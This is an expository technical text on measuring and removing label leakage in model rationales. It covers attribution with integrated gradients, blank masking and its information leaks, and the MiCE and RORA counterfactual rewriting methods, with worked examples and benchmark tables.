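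Multiple-choice questions need a different detector because the options change from one question to the next, so a classifier with one fixed output per label can't be used. For the commonsense questions behind CoS-E and ECQA, Jiang and colleagues use a pair of LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word and carry information forward from earlier words. One LSTM encodes the question text and the other encodes the options, and the model predicts the option whose vector has the largest dot product with the text's vector. The rationale has to be part of the text, since only words that the model receives as input can be scored. An LSTM is more sensitive to context than FastText, but Jiang and colleagues wanted the least contextual model that could handle changing options.

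### From scores to flagged words

RORA flags words by their average score over the whole dataset, not their score in a single rationale, and uses that average wherever the token occurs. Jiang and colleagues do this mainly because scores computed separately for each label might flag different positions, and the evaluator could then infer the label from which positions were flagged.

Averaging also makes the scores more stable. Suppose each word is scored by how much it helps the detector predict the correct label, and "horses" pushes the detector slightly towards True. "Horses" then scores +0.03 in a rationale for True and −0.03 in one for False, so its average over a balanced dataset is near zero. "True", as part of "The answer is True", appears only where it helps, so its average stays positive. However, averaging gives a word the same score in every context. If "not" has a high average,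 RORA flags it both in "Dessert cannot be made of vegetables" and in a harmless remark that horses are not small.

A dataset-wide average makes less sense when the options differ from question to question. "Rio" reveals the answer in the question about disco, but in another question it might be an option that the rationale rejects. The average then depends on how often each option is right.

Jiang and colleagues flag tokens whose average is above 0.01 when T5 is the evaluator, and above 0.005 when it is DeBERTa, a larger language model. As an alternative, they flag only the top-scoring token. This always flags something, even in a rationale that leaks nothing, whereas a threshold may flag nothing.

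Both thresholds are low. If the scores are in units of probability, as in the worked example, the scores in a True/False rationale can add up to at most 0.5, the difference between complete uncertainty and certainty. Spread evenly over 50 words, that is 0.01 per word. In the eight-word example, a threshold of 0.1 flags only "True", while a threshold of 0.01 also flags "ride", "horses" and "answer".

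Jiang and colleagues set the thresholds so that most rationales in a small training sample had more than one flagged token beyond what a top-k rule would select. This ensures that RORA flags enough words, but not that it flags the right ones. Flagging too many is acceptable because the rewriting model tends to restore words that do not depend on the label.

They also tried five thresholds on StrategyQA with DeBERTa as the evaluator. At the highest, the facts followed by "The answer is True" still scored above the facts alone. As the threshold fell and RORA flagged more words, the score with the added answer dropped slightly below the score for the facts alone, and the two then moved together. The score of restated questions such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" fell steeply to about zero as the threshold dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. Rationales from four language models ranked as expected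 at every threshold. A low threshold therefore works as intended on this dataset, but the test measures only how the flags affect the final score, not whether a reader would call the flagged words leaks.

### Errors to expect

Even a model that can't reason will learn that certain words go with one answer, and some words go with an answer because they carry the evidence for it. Many StrategyQA questions ask whether somebody could have done something, and often the person lived too early. If the question is whether Aristotle used a laptop, the date of his death is the reason the answer is "False". A bag-of-words detector trained on enough such cases will learn that "died" goes with "False" and flag the word, even though it is a necessary part of the argument.

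Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) meet the same difficulty in *DBR*, which aims to stop BERT from relying on shortcuts, such as treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. They use integrated gradients to pick the highest-scoring tokens in each training text, but point out that these tokens may be genuine evidence. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", the top token is "excellent", and without it a model cannot learn what makes a review positive.

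Li and colleagues' remedy is to mask the top tokens only some of the time. A separate model predicts the label from only the top tokens of a text. If it is confident, those tokens are probably enough to predict the label, and the text counts as a strong shortcut case. They measure confidence by the variance of the predicted probabilities. With three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of about 0.24, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have a variance of about 0.003. They rescale the variances within each training batch to run from 0 to 1 and use each text's result as its probability of being masked, drawing again in every pass through the data. BERT then trains on the original texts with a penalty for predicting differently on the masked versions.

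The table gives accuracies in percent. MNLI is the inference dataset BERT was trained on, and common shortcuts fail on the other test sets.

| Training | MNLI | HANS (inference) | Symmetric FEVER, version 1 (fact-checking) | PAWS (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 33.5 |
| Always masking the top tokens | 83.9 | 67.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
| Masking with a probability | 84.5 | 68.6 | 59.2 | 41.8 |

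Soft masking beats constant masking everywhere in the table, by 0.6 to 4.1 points, but it does not solve the problem of "excellent". A model given only this word will be very confident that the review is positive, so the text gets a high probability of masking. The method protects texts whose top tokens are too weak to predict the label, but it does little to protect strong words that are genuine evidence. Because of the rescaling, the text with the most confident prediction in each batch always has its tokens masked, even if the batch contains no shortcuts.

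The opposite error is to miss a leak that is spread across several words. Stock phrases in e-SNLI, such as "X is another form of Y", can cause this. Each word in the phrase also occurs elsewhere, and FastText ignores word order, so it can't detect the phrase as a unit and treats each common word as only weak evidence of a leak. A language model acting as judge might recognise the phrase.

Restated questions are harder still. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" reveals the label by having no "not", and an attribution method cannot score an absent word. A bag-of-words detector has to compensate by weighting "not" heavily towards False and every ordinary word slightly towards True. If each of the six words contributes 0.4, the logit is 2.4, the probability rises by 0.417 and each word gets 0.069. A threshold of 0.1 would flag none of them and one of 0.01 would flag all six, which fits the sweep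 results for restated questions.

Averaging signed scores over the dataset could spoil this. The same six words in "Chuck Norris could not ride a horse" count against the correct label, so their scores would cancel and only "not" would remain. Averaging absolute scores would keep the six words, but it would also keep "horses", which signed averaging rightly removes. Jiang and colleagues do not say which average they use, so anyone who reimplements the method should try both and compare the flagged words.

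### The dispute over the reference input and the path

A black picture is a fairly natural way to represent no input for images, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use the zero vector as the baseline and admit that no real text corresponds to it. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

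Other candidates are the padding token PAD, which fills short texts to a common length; the [MASK] token, which models such as BERT learn to replace with a suitable word; and the average of all word vectors. A good reference should give an output near zero, so Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, tested a model on inputs made only of PAD or only of [MASK]. With a single token, the outputs were similar, at 1.40 for PAD and 1.36 for [MASK], but with 100 tokens they were 1.12 for PAD and only 0.07 for [MASK]. They suggest that [MASK] is neutral because it stands in for every kind of word during training.

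They object mainly to the straight path, because a point halfway between the zero vector and the vector for "horse" may not be close to any word, so the model's gradient there may mean little. They still space their points evenly along the straight line, but at each point they find the nearest real words, pick one, and adjust its vector so that every coordinate moves steadily from the reference to the input.

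On a set of film reviews, masking the 20% of words that their method ranked highest lowered the output of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by 0.389. The drop was 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.301 for an earlier method that also steps through real words. Part of the gain over the earlier method may come from the reference, since the earlier method starts from PAD and theirs starts from [MASK]. The comparison also suits a method that starts from [MASK], because it judges methods by masking words.

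The new path is also less accurate. Depending on the model and dataset, the sum of its scores is typically off by 15 to 31%, far more than the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues consider acceptable. Aghababaei and colleagues kept the straight line for their RoBERTa classifier, noting that the earlier word-by-word path had not consistently improved results on that model and takes much longer to compute.

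Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Jacobian Scopes*, arguing that attribution for large language models works better without the path. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the gradient at the actual input points to the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients instead gives most of the credit to the first few words of the text. Liu and colleagues traced this to the start of the path. At 1% of the way along, the input is almost empty, and the model behaves as it never does on real text. Its attention concentrates on the earliest positions, a known tendency of these models. Gradients at this stage are also large, so they dominate the sum. Integrated gradients also takes about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

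They tested this on six models by blanking out the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. A larger fall means the method found more important tokens. The table compares integrated gradients with the product of gradient and input.

| Model | Story endings, integrated gradients | Story endings, gradient times input | Translation, integrated gradients | Translation, gradient times input |
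|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that path integration makes attributions worse in the settings they studied, but their own figures are more mixed. Integrated gradients does much worse on two of the models and about equally well on both Qwen models. For translation with Gemma-3 4B, it beats every other method they tried, but not when they replace the tokens with padding instead of zeros. They also score each token by the length of its vector rather than the sum of its entries, so positive and negative parts at the early positions can't cancel. The test does show that a path from the zero vector can produce very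 poor attributions, depending on the large language model.

One solution is to train a model that learns to treat a particular token as missing information. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model that learned by filling in masked tokens throughout its training. The model learned that [MASK] means it has no information about that position, so they use [MASK] as the reference for integrated gradients. They argue that models trained only to predict the next word have no such reference, because their training doesn't teach them to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information.

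Aswal and Hudelot likewise start from a masked prompt, in a smaller model of a similar kind, and 12 points along the path were enough for the scores to add up within their tolerance. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar to the model. That seems too strong, because masked training covers both ends of the path, but no training text contains a mixture such as the vector halfway between [MASK] and "horse".

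Little of this applies to a FastText detector. It has no attention and no position information, so attribution can't build up on the first words just because they come first. Its only nonlinear step is the last one, which converts the logit to a probability. Halfway along the path in the worked example, the logit is 1.5, a value that ordinary rationales also produce.

Changing the reference has a limited effect. If every one of the n words starts from a reference token that contributes r to the logit, word i receives

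$$\text{IG}_i = \frac{c_i - r}{S - nr}\,\big(\sigma(S) - \sigma(nr)\big)$$

This lowers every contribution by the same amount and then multiplies them all by the same positive factor, so the ranking of words within a rationale stays the same. With r = 0.1 in the eight-word example, "True" gets 0.275 instead of 0.362 and "answer" gets 0 instead of 0.015. A borderline word can cross the threshold, but "True" still scores far above the other words.

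The choice of path also matters little. Adding the words one at a time, instead of following a straight line, would give "True" an attribution between 0.307 and 0.417 and "ride" one between 0.016 and 0.074, depending on the order.

For the LSTM detector used on multiple-choice questions, the choice of reference can change how the words rank as well as their scores. The LSTM takes in words one at a time, so an unusual vector early in the text can affect how it processes everything after it. It is therefore worth computing this detector's scores from two references and checking whether the same words cross the threshold.

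## Why replacing the words with blanks is not enough

The simplest way to hide the revealing words that the detector has flagged is blank masking, which replaces each one with a placeholder such as [MASK] or deletes it. It needs no text generator, and a reader can easily see what is missing. It works for the horse rationale that ends in "The answer is True", because rationales for True and for False then both end in "The answer is [MASK]" and the facts before that sentence stay the same.

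### What blanks do well

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) used blanks to measure how much language models rely on answers stated in the text. Courts publish their decisions with labels, such as the type of court or the form of the decision, that make convenient test questions. But a model can often copy the answer from the text, because a Polish judgment is headed "WYROK" ("judgment") and a decision of France's highest court opens with the court's name.

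To find such cases, Ovcharov ran a keyword scan without a model. It searches the first 1,500 characters for the names of the possible labels and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. In six tasks, the scan was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. For these tasks, Ovcharov replaced the label names and their inflected forms (wyrok, wyroku, wyrokiem and so on) with [MASK], making 6 to 10 replacements per document on average. Ovcharov then reran the scan and nine language models on the masked documents. The table gives accuracies in percent and changes in percentage points.

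| Task | Most common label | Scan before | Scan after | Median change, nine models | Largest loss | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, form of decision | 50 | 96.5 | 51.2 | −15.6 | −47.5 | −0.1 |
| France, type of court | 33 | 83.9 | 33.2 | −1.1 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| Poland, form of decision | 33 | 66.5 | 33.2 | −8.3 | −11.6 | −0.8 |
| Czech Republic, form of decision | 50 | 56.3 | 45.8 | −15.5 | −26.0 | −4.2 |
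| Lithuania, type of court | 25 | 48.8 | 25.1 | −14.8 | −27.2 | +0.9 |
| France, form of decision | 21 | 45.0 | 16.9 | −13.9 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

Thirty-nine of the 54 model-task combinations showed a statistically significant loss. The scan poorly predicted which tasks would show losses. It solved most of the French court-type task, yet the typical model lost only about a point there. The models differed most on the Dutch task.

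| Model | Dutch task, names visible | Dutch task, names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 99.6 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 52.3 |

Before masking, the models had nearly the same accuracy. Masking lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by almost 48 points, to near chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that masking hardly affected in any of the six tasks. Its remaining accuracy may not come from legal reasoning, because one of the two Dutch labels covers opinions by the Procurator General, and the name of that office stays in the metadata after masking. Ovcharov left such cues in on purpose and treats the masked accuracy as an upper limit on what a task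 measures beyond looking up the label.

Ovcharov masked the documents that the models had to classify, not explanations of their answers. This is easier because the names of a country's courts fit on a short list, while an explanation can signal "True" in many ways.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) masks explanations to measure how well each one singles out the answer a model chose. The models answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. GPT-4o hides every mention of any answer option in the explanation. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, then gives each option a probability. The score is the probability of the chosen answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all options.

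In one example, the question is what time of day a photo shows. The model wrongly answers "noon" and explains that the sun is at its highest point. The entailment model gives noon 0.98, afternoon 0.72 and morning 0.01, so the score is 0.57. Hiding all the options guards against leaks by elimination, but it leaves in "the sun is at its highest point", which is almost a definition of noon. Scores for correct answers averaged 0.26 higher than scores for wrong ones on one of the three datasets and 0.10 higher on another, with no difference on the third. Those figures measure whether the score tracks correctness, which it could do even if some of the leak remained.

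Chess gives a sharper test because a move is either right or wrong. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in endgame puzzles and explain them. Another model then had to name the chosen move from the position and the explanation. With the explanations intact, Llama-3.3-70B named it in 68% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 74%. With all mentions of the move masked, the rates fell to 7% and 2%. The models reached 5% and 1% from the position alone, so nearly all the apparent value of the explanations came from stating the move.

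Blanks work best when every possible answer would put a word in the same place. "True" and "False" both follow "The answer is", and every court decision names some court. But many leaks come from words that have no counterpart under the other answer. For example, a negative sentence contains "not" where the matching positive sentence has no word, so a blank there can still reveal the answer.

### Grammar around the gap

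Take one rationale for True and one for False:

- "Norris rode horses in his films."
- "Norris did not ride horses in his films."

If the detector has flagged "did" and "not", the first sentence stays the same and the second becomes "Norris [MASK] ride horses in his films." English puts negation on an auxiliary verb, so the main verb loses its past tense. A reader who sees "ride" instead of "rode" can guess that the blank held "did not". It might have held "could" or "would", but an evaluator only needs to guess right more often than chance. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models exploit such clues. This is unsurprising because models such as BERT and T5 learned English largely by filling in blanks.

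Deleting the words does not help, because the gap in "Norris ride horses" is just as conspicuous. Widening the blank to include the verb would give "Norris [MASK] horses in his films" for both "rode" and "did not ride", provided that a single placeholder replaces the whole run of words. With one placeholder per word, one blank would mean "rode" and three would mean "did not ride". The wider blank also removes the verb, so the reader can no longer tell that the sentence was about riding.

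The surrounding content can also reveal a hidden word. *TRAP* (2026), a benchmark on keeping private details out of reach of AI models, includes a condition where masks are placed using the correct labels for every private field. Privacy scores in that condition still level off somewhere above 90%, partly because a visible age and birth month can be enough to work out a full date of birth. Similarly, the rationale about the sun at its highest point can give away its hidden word.

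### What the pattern of blanks reveals

Suppose the grammar gives nothing away. The positions of the blanks may still do so. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information with an identity:

$$I(x'; Y) = I(Y; x' \mid M) + I(Y; M) - I(Y; M \mid x')$$

Y is the label, M the pattern of masked and unmasked positions, and x′ the text after masking. I is ordinary mutual information, which measures how much an ideal reader can learn about one variable from another. The left side is the information the masked text gives about the label. The first term on the right, feature information, is what the remaining words add once the pattern is known. The second, mask information, is what the pattern reveals by itself. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the pattern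 would still add once the masked text is known. Placeholders make the pattern visible in the masked text, so the mitigator is zero and nothing offsets the mask information.

For example, suppose half the rationales in a dataset are for True and half are for False. The only flagged word is "not", which occurs in 80% of the rationales for False and 10% of those for True, and the other words are unrelated to the label. Guessing False whenever there is a blank, and True otherwise, is right 85% of the time. The blank carries 0.40 bits of information about the label, the same amount as the word it replaced.

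| Treatment of "not" | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Revealed by the masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with [MASK] | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Delete without trace | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Deleting a word usually leaves a trace, and when it doesn't, it may reverse the meaning. For example, "Horses are not small" is a reason to think that horses can carry a person, but deleting "not" leaves a false statement that suggests they can't.

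Rong and colleagues measured how much a mask alone reveals about a picture's class, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They selected pixels with a smoothed version of integrated gradients and gave a network only the positions of those pixels. It classified almost 80% of the pictures correctly, compared with 85% for full pictures. Blanking a fixed list of flagged words should reveal less than these masks, which were computed separately for each picture, but the "not" example shows that it can still reveal a lot.

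The pattern of blanks can even reveal the label by itself. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a model trained to select important features can encode the label in its choice of a single feature. For example, it could keep the first word of every text for True and the second for False. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) looked for such codes in established attribution methods, using artificial datasets with known logical rules. Integrated gradients rarely produced one on the simple datasets, but the masks consistently carried information about the label on datasets built around an exclusive "or", where the answer depends on whether two conditions differ.

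For pictures, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the gaps hard to find. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 before the new filling and 0.61 with it. Words have no such average, so text needs a different way of hiding the gaps.

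### Blanks chosen with the answer in view

The choice of words to mask can create a leak that was not in the rationale. Attribution methods explain the prediction of a particular label, and someone preparing a dataset would naturally choose the correct label. For example, the rationale "Norris rides well but fears horses" does not clearly argue for either label, but "rides" counts towards True and "fears" towards False. With two labels, switching from one to the other reverses the sign of each word's score. If the correct label is True, masking the top-scoring word gives "Norris [MASK] well but fears horses", and if it is False, "Norris rides well but [MASK] horses". An evaluator trained on enough of these examples learns to choose the side with the missing word.

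Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove a general version of this for methods that keep the top-scoring features and hide the rest. They call a method class-dependent if its scores depend on the label it is asked to explain, as those of integrated gradients do. Their lemma is that for some such method e and some distribution of data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x_{\text{top}(e(x,y))})\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y \mid x)\big]$$

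F is the true probability of the label y, x is the full input, and the subscript "top" marks the features the method keeps. The inequality means that part of the input can predict the label better than the whole input, which is possible only if the choice of features itself carries information.

Their proof uses two inputs. The first lies anywhere between 0 and 1, the second is always 0.5, and the probability of True is their average. If the first input is 0.2, True has a probability of 0.35 and False 0.65. When the label is True, the method then shows only the second input, and an evaluator gives True a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.35 from the full input. When the label is False, the method shows only the first input, and the evaluator gives False 0.65, the same as from the full input. An evaluator that had learned this selection rule would do even better, because a low first input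 is visible only when the label is False.

Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain", where hiding "denies" might raise the patient's apparent risk of readmission from 55% to 80%. They also tested the effect on heart recordings, retinal images and discharge summaries. When they computed attributions for the true label, many of the usual methods selected features that predicted it better than the full input did. Imperfect models could cause some of this excess. Two methods never see the label, and so cannot leak it on average, but the features they selected also predicted it slightly better than the full input on some of the data. Their excess was smaller, which suggests that most of the effect in the other methods was leakage.

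The remedy is to choose features using only the input. According to a second lemma, the selected part then cannot, on average, predict the label better than the whole. RORA's dataset-wide averaging meets this condition because whether "rides" is on the list does not depend on the label of the rationale being masked. Computing the scores for the label that the detector predicts, rather than the correct one, would also meet it. But the lemma only guarantees that masking adds no leak to those already in the rationale. In the example with "not", the list is the same for every rationale, and the blanks still predict the label correctly 85% of the time.

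### Why a lower score is hard to interpret

Besides making a rationale look too informative, blanks can also make it look worse than it is, because an evaluator trained on ordinary sentences may behave oddly on sentences with many blanks.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, describe a film review classifier that rates "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with a probability of 99.1%. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with the token for unknown words lowers this to 71.7%. When the only word left is "words", the probability rises to 94.8%, although nothing positive remains in the text.

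They also compared BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments, where the two detect toxic comments about equally well. They masked the words of each comment one by one, starting with the most important. BERT's classification never changed for 9% of the comments, compared with 86% for RoBERTa. About nine in ten of these comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic, so RoBERTa's behaviour looks better. But the difference reflects how the models react to blanks more than it reflects the comments themselves. Crothers and colleagues found that masking moves a text's internal representation away from those of ordinary texts. In reviews averaging about 12 tokens, masking two words was enough to move it well outside the usual range.

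When a language model writes out its answer, masking may also change the answer's format. On the Lithuanian task, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 18.7 points after masking. It also gave 226 multi-line answers, up from 89, and the scoring uses only the first line. Ovcharov therefore attributes part of the loss to format.

The chess results raise the same doubt. Llama's replies contained a readable move in 88% of cases with the full explanations but only 44% with the masked ones, and unreadable replies counted as failures. Among readable replies alone, Llama's success rate still falls from 77% to 17%, and Qwen's from 89% to 5%. Most of the drop therefore seems real, unless the unreadable replies came mainly from the easier positions.

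The usual solution to unfamiliar text is to retrain the evaluator on it. After an evaluator has trained on thousands of masked rationales, blanks are no longer unfamiliar, so a low score is better evidence that the remaining words are uninformative. However, during retraining the evaluator could also learn what the blanks stand for, and so pick up the verb forms, the position of "not" and the label-dependent choices. Jiang and colleagues show that keeping the original rationales in the training data beside the masked ones doesn't solve this problem.

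Jethani and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training a single model on randomly chosen masks. The model sees blanks during training, but their positions are unrelated to the label, so it can't learn to predict the label from them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) applies the same idea to tables and images. For each training example, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each feature with that probability. It also adds some cases with every feature hidden and some with none hidden. For rationales, random masks would stop the evaluator from learning that a blank usually means "not", but it could still infer that "Norris [MASK] ride" needs an auxiliary verb, because that information is in the remaining words.

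### Checking the masked text

Researchers can test whether blanks remove the leak by training a new explanation-only classifier on masked rationales and evaluating it on held-out ones. If the leak is gone, the classifier's accuracy should fall to about chance.

The classifier has to be new, because the old detector relied on the words that are now missing and will do badly whatever else the text reveals. The keyword scan of the court decisions has the same limitation, since it searches for the names that Ovcharov removed. On the Dutch task the scan's accuracy fell to 51.2%, the best result one could hope for from the removal, while Claude Sonnet 5 still got 99.9% of the same documents right.

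A pass therefore shows only that this kind of classifier cannot recover the label. A small model might miss a verb form that a large one would use, so the test should include a model at least as capable as the evaluator. The size of the test set matters too. Jiang and colleagues held back 229 StrategyQA questions for testing, and on that many, a classifier guessing at random could easily score anywhere from about 43.5% to 56.5%. If 13% of the rationales revealed their label completely, the expected accuracy would be 56.5%, so a leak of that size could go unnoticed.

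Some leaks can be detected only with the question. A rationale that rejects four of five options by name reveals the fifth only to someone who has the list, so in multiple-choice tasks the classifier should see the options. A masked rationale can also pass the classifier's test without preserving any of the reasons, since a text of only blanks would pass too. Checking whether the reasons have survived requires testing whether an evaluator does better with the question and the masked rationale than with the question alone.

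If the classifier beats chance, something in the masked text still predicts the label, but it may be a genuine reason, as in the hamburger rationale. To check whether the blanks are responsible, one can replace all the remaining words with a second placeholder, so that only the pattern of blanks is left, and train the classifier again. If it still beats chance, the pattern of blanks predicts the label. Lowering the threshold to mask more words may then make the label easier to predict, because each new blank adds to the pattern. The blanks have to be filled with words, and the same kinds of words have to appear whichever answer is correct.

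## Rewriting the flagged words to suit other answers

A text generator can fill the blanks so that the explanation reads normally again. In a counterfactual rewrite, the generator replaces the flagged words with words that suit a chosen label, which need not be the correct one. RORA takes its generator from MiCE, a method that *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced for a different purpose.

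### How MiCE changes a prediction

MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, explains why a classifier gave one answer rather than another. In one example, the question is how Ann and her children are going to Linda's home. The passage is a letter whose writer promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the model answers "by train". To explain why it did not answer "on foot", MiCE changes "the train station" to "your home on foot" and "our town" to "our house". The model then answers "on foot", so the edit shows some of the words that the original answer depended on.

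Before editing, MiCE needs an infiller, a model that fills in blanks. Ross and colleagues start from T5, which learned to fill in missing spans during pretraining. For each training text, they compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each token's vector and sum the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They mask the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest sums, replacing each run of neighbouring masked tokens with a single placeholder. They then put the label in front of the text and train T5 to restore the missing words. Because the classifier relies most on these words, the label helps predict them, so T5 learns to use it.

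To edit a text, MiCE masks it in the same way but puts a different label in front, the one the classifier considers second most likely. T5 then fills the blanks with words that suit this label. To change the prediction without rewriting more than necessary, MiCE runs a binary search over the share of the text it masks, between 0% and 55%. It tries four shares, moving to a smaller one if an edit changes the prediction and to a larger one otherwise. T5 writes 15 candidates at each share. If none of them changes the prediction, the three that came closest go into another round of editing, a procedure known as beam search, for at most three rounds in total.

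Ross and colleagues tested this on film reviews (IMDB), on newsgroup posts in six topics (Newsgroups) and on multiple-choice reading questions (RACE). They report three measures:

- The flip rate is the share of texts for which MiCE reached the new label.
- Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the original.
- Fluency compares how hard the words of the edited and original texts are for a language model to predict, and a value of 1 means that they are equally hard.

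The table compares the full method with a version whose infiller trained on randomly chosen blanks.

| Dataset | Blanks in training | Flip rate (%) | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Highest gradients | 100.0 | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| IMDB | Random | 100.0 | 0.257 | 0.958 |
| Newsgroups | Highest gradients | 99.2 | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| Newsgroups | Random | 96.8 | 0.378 | 0.928 |
| RACE | Highest gradients | 91.5 | 0.331 | 0.981 |
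| RACE | Random | 79.9 | 0.440 | 0.953 |

On film reviews, the flip rate is hardly informative, because a search through dozens of candidates nearly always finds one that works. T5 without any additional training flipped 99.5% of the reviews, but it changed 36% of the words. A better infiller mainly makes the edits smaller, and including the label has a similar effect. With the label in front during both training and editing, the average edit changed 17.3% of a review. Leaving it out of either stage, or both, raised this to between 32.7% and 36.9%, while the flip rate never fell below 99.4%.

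The search takes a lot of computation. The first round produces 60 candidates and each later round produces 180. Editing a review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

An edit can also change the prediction without changing the meaning of the text. In one glowing review, MiCE replaced only the rating "7/10" with "4/10", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. Among the 902 reviews where an edit of at most 5% was enough to change the prediction, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE replaced ratings far more often than their frequency would suggest. This is a weakness if the aim is to write a convincing negative review, but it is encouraging for leak removal. A rating at the end of a review is much like "The answer is True" at the end of a rationale, since both give the verdict without a reason.

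### Rewriting only the leak

RORA uses the infiller from MiCE but drops the search. Jiang and colleagues join the label, the question and the rationale into one input, mask only the flagged spans in the rationale, and train T5 to restore them. They then fill the same blanks again for every possible label e. From the original data, which consist of questions X, rationales R and correct labels Y, this produces one new dataset per label:

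$$D^e = (X, R^e, Y) \quad \text{for every label } e$$

Here R^e is the rationale rewritten towards e. The question and its correct label stay the same, even where the rewritten rationale supports a different label.

Take the horse rationale with the added answer, and suppose that the detector has flagged "True", "ride", "horses" and "answer", as it would at the low threshold in the earlier worked example. The infiller receives a label, the question whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and this text:

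"Chuck Norris is a person. [A] are bigger than people. People can [B]. The [C] is [D]."

A well-trained infiller should fill the blanks as follows.

| Blank | With True in front | With False in front |
|---|---|---|
| A | Horses | Horses |
| B | ride horses | ride horses |
| C | answer | answer |
| D | True | False |

Only the last word differs, so the facts about people and horses are still there. Every rationale in the dataset rewritten towards True now ends in "The answer is True", even when the correct label is False. Because the last word is always the same, it can't help an evaluator predict the correct label.

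The version for False contradicts itself, because its facts support True but its last sentence states False. MiCE would reject it if the classifier still predicted True, and might then write "People cannot ride horses", which would remove the original reason. Jiang and colleagues do not require the rewrite to change the classifier's prediction. Their method therefore also needs much less computation, since a True/False rationale takes two outputs instead of 60 or more.

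Filling the blanks also removes some of the grammatical clues they leave. A single placeholder can stand for any number of words, so if the detector has flagged all of "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", the infiller can write the same sentence for True and "Chuck Norris could not ride a horse" for False. In "Norris did not ride horses in his films", where "did not" is blank, the infiller can write "used to" for True, which fits the verb "ride".

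The question has to stay visible to the infiller. "People can [B]" could be completed in many ways on its own, but a question about riding a horse makes "ride horses" an obvious choice.

### Why wrongly flagged words usually come back

In the table, the infiller restored "horses", "ride" and "answer" although the detector had flagged them. Jiang and colleagues explain this with V-information, the measure of how much a class of models can learn about one thing from another. Training the infiller amounts to estimating

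$$I_V(Y \to R \mid X) = H_V(R \mid X) - H_V(R \mid X, Y)$$

which is how much the label helps to predict the rationale when the question is known. The score of a rationale runs in the opposite direction, from rationale to label. If the label doesn't help to predict a word, switching the label should not change it. For instance, the infiller might give "horses" a probability of 0.95 with True in front and 0.94 with False in front, and so write it both times. The last word of "The answer is True" might go from 0.99 to 0.01.

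This is why RORA can use a low threshold and flag many harmless words. Jiang and colleagues say this is also why their scores stay stable across thresholds, as long as the wrongly flagged words are not strongly correlated with the label.

Evidence words such as "died", which tends to appear with the answer False in StrategyQA, often violate that condition. In a rationale about Aristotle and laptops, the infiller might therefore change "Aristotle died in 322 BC" to "Aristotle lived in 322 BC" when the answer True precedes the rationale. This does little harm as long as the rewrite keeps the year.

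Jiang and colleagues do not mention that a word can be unrelated to the label and still be impossible to guess. If the year "322" is blanked out, the infiller will probably write some other number, perhaps the same wrong one in both versions. Names and quantities have the same problem. The evaluator then trains on false facts, although its test rationales contain the true ones.

Restoring words also becomes harder with more blanks. T5's original training masked only 15% of each text. When Ross and colleagues masked up to 55%, the output tended to become disordered after the 28th blank, and they had to merge blanks only one or two tokens apart. Most StrategyQA rationales are too short to contain that many blanks, but longer explanations may contain them.

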